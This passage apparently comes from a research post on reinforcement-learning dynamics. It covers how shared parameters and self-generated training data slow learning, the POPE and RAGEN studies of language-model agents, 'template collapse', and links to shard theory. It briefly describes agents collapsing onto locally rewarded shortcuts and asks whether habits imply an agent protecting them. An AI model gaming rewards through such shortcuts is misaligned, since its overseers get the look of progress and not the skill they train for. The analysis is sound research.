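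With exact averages, the only stable end point has both contexts at 100%, so the delay isn't permanent. It can grow much longer with more contexts. In simulations with eight, most runs learned the last few one at a time, and each wait was far longer than the one before. Giving each context its own network or table of parameters removed the long delays. So did training on uniformly random actions instead of actions from the current policy. The long delays therefore required both shared parameters and a policy that generated its own training data.

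Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, looked for the same effect in a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. They called a mathematics problem hard if the model failed it in all 128 attempts. When they mixed 256 hard problems with 256 easier ones, the model solved more hard problems at first, but progress then levelled off below what it achieved when trained on the hard problems alone.

Qu and colleagues also trained on just one hard and one easy problem. An unrelated easy problem made the model much slower to learn the hard one. A related easy problem did less harm, though they give conflicting accounts of whether it was better or worse than having no easy problem. GRPO gets no update from the hard problem until the model solves it once, while the easy problem keeps changing the shared weights.

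### When the policy chooses its situations

In training on single answers, prompts usually come from a list that the model can't change. An agent that acts over many steps has more control, because its early actions determine what it faces later. If every situation has its own logits, the average update for action a in situation x is

change in z(a | x) = α · d(x) · π(a | x) · (Q(x, a) − V(x))

Here d(x) is how often the agent meets situation x, Q(x, a) is the average reward that follows action a, and V(x) is the average of Q(x, a) over all actions. The new factor is d(x), which depends on the policy.

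Suppose an agent starts each task by choosing between two tools. It succeeds 90% of the time with the familiar tool and 5% of the time with the unfamiliar one, though with practice it could succeed every time with the unfamiliar one. At first it picks each tool equally often, but the familiar tool brings more reward, so training makes the agent pick it more often. Once the agent picks the familiar tool 99% of the time, it practises with the other in only 1% of tasks and learns to use it 50 times more slowly than at the start.

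Saturation doesn't stop the agent from reinforcing its preference for a familiar tool over another. Once the agent succeeds every time with the familiar tool, the updates to how it uses that tool disappear. But the tool's reward advantage is now at its largest, so at any given probability of choosing it, the updates that favour choosing it are larger than before. Reward from a saturated habit can therefore keep reinforcing the earlier actions that lead to it, as in Turner's example of the baby who learns to make its way to juice. The agent will still try the other tool occasionally, so its preference may eventually reverse, but this may take a long time.

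Schaul and colleagues expected the same pattern in reinforcement learning generally, with agents spending more time where they already see reward. In the four-room experiment, Chung and colleagues showed that an agent can get stuck even when the exact future value of every action is calculated for each update, so the failures didn't come from bad value estimates.

Some mistakes keep an agent from reaching a whole range of situations it could learn from. *TSR* (2026) gives the example of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. A box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out, so the agent can no longer solve the puzzle or learn how to from that attempt. The paper proposes searching among several possible courses of action while collecting training data, which makes successful ones more common.

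Changing the starting situation can also help. Qu and colleagues gave their model the opening of a human-written solution to each hard problem and had it write the rest. They trained on these prompts alongside the original problems. The reward was the same, but the openings brought the model to situations in which it could earn that reward. The model then solved more of the hard problems without help, and its pass@8 was about 13% higher than after training on the mixtures of easy and hard problems.

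Some evidence suggests that agents narrow their own experience. In *RAGEN* (2025), language-model agents trained with PPO or GRPO improved at first on Sokoban and a simple bandit task, then collapsed. Their later attempts repeated familiar patterns of reasoning. *RAGEN* calls this an "Echo Trap" and attributes it to training that may have reinforced locally rewarded shortcuts too strongly. The collapse isn't inevitable, since both methods succeeded on WebShop, a simulated shopping task.

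An entropy bonus might not detect such a collapse. *RAGEN-2* (2026) distinguishes how much a model's reasoning varies on one input from how much it depends on the input. Suppose an agent picks at random from the same eight stock arguments in every situation. Its reasoning has high entropy on every input but carries no information about the situation. The paper calls this "template collapse" and measures it with *mutual information*, which is zero in this example. An ordinary entropy bonus rewards variation within each input, whether or not the model responds differently to different inputs.

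### Competing contexts and shard theory

The goblin case partly fits shard theory's view that influences are tied to particular contexts, since the habit was much stronger with the Nerdy prompt. It also shows that a reward in one context can strengthen a habit well outside it. A shard that formed in one situation could therefore keep getting stronger through rewards in others, even after the original situation stopped providing useful updates.

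In the multiplication task and in ray interference, contexts compete during training, when their updates push the same weights in different directions. This differs from competition between shards, which occurs when the agent acts and several influences favour different actions in one situation. None of these studies examined a network's internals for separate influences of that kind, so the resemblance to shard theory is only an analogy here.

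The link to self-chaining shards is closer, because the formula for d(x) shows how a successful habit can reinforce the actions that lead to it. But the formula applies equally to a table of probabilities with no values or foresight. It explains why an agent may keep returning to situations that suit its habits, but doesn't show that the agent wants to protect those habits.
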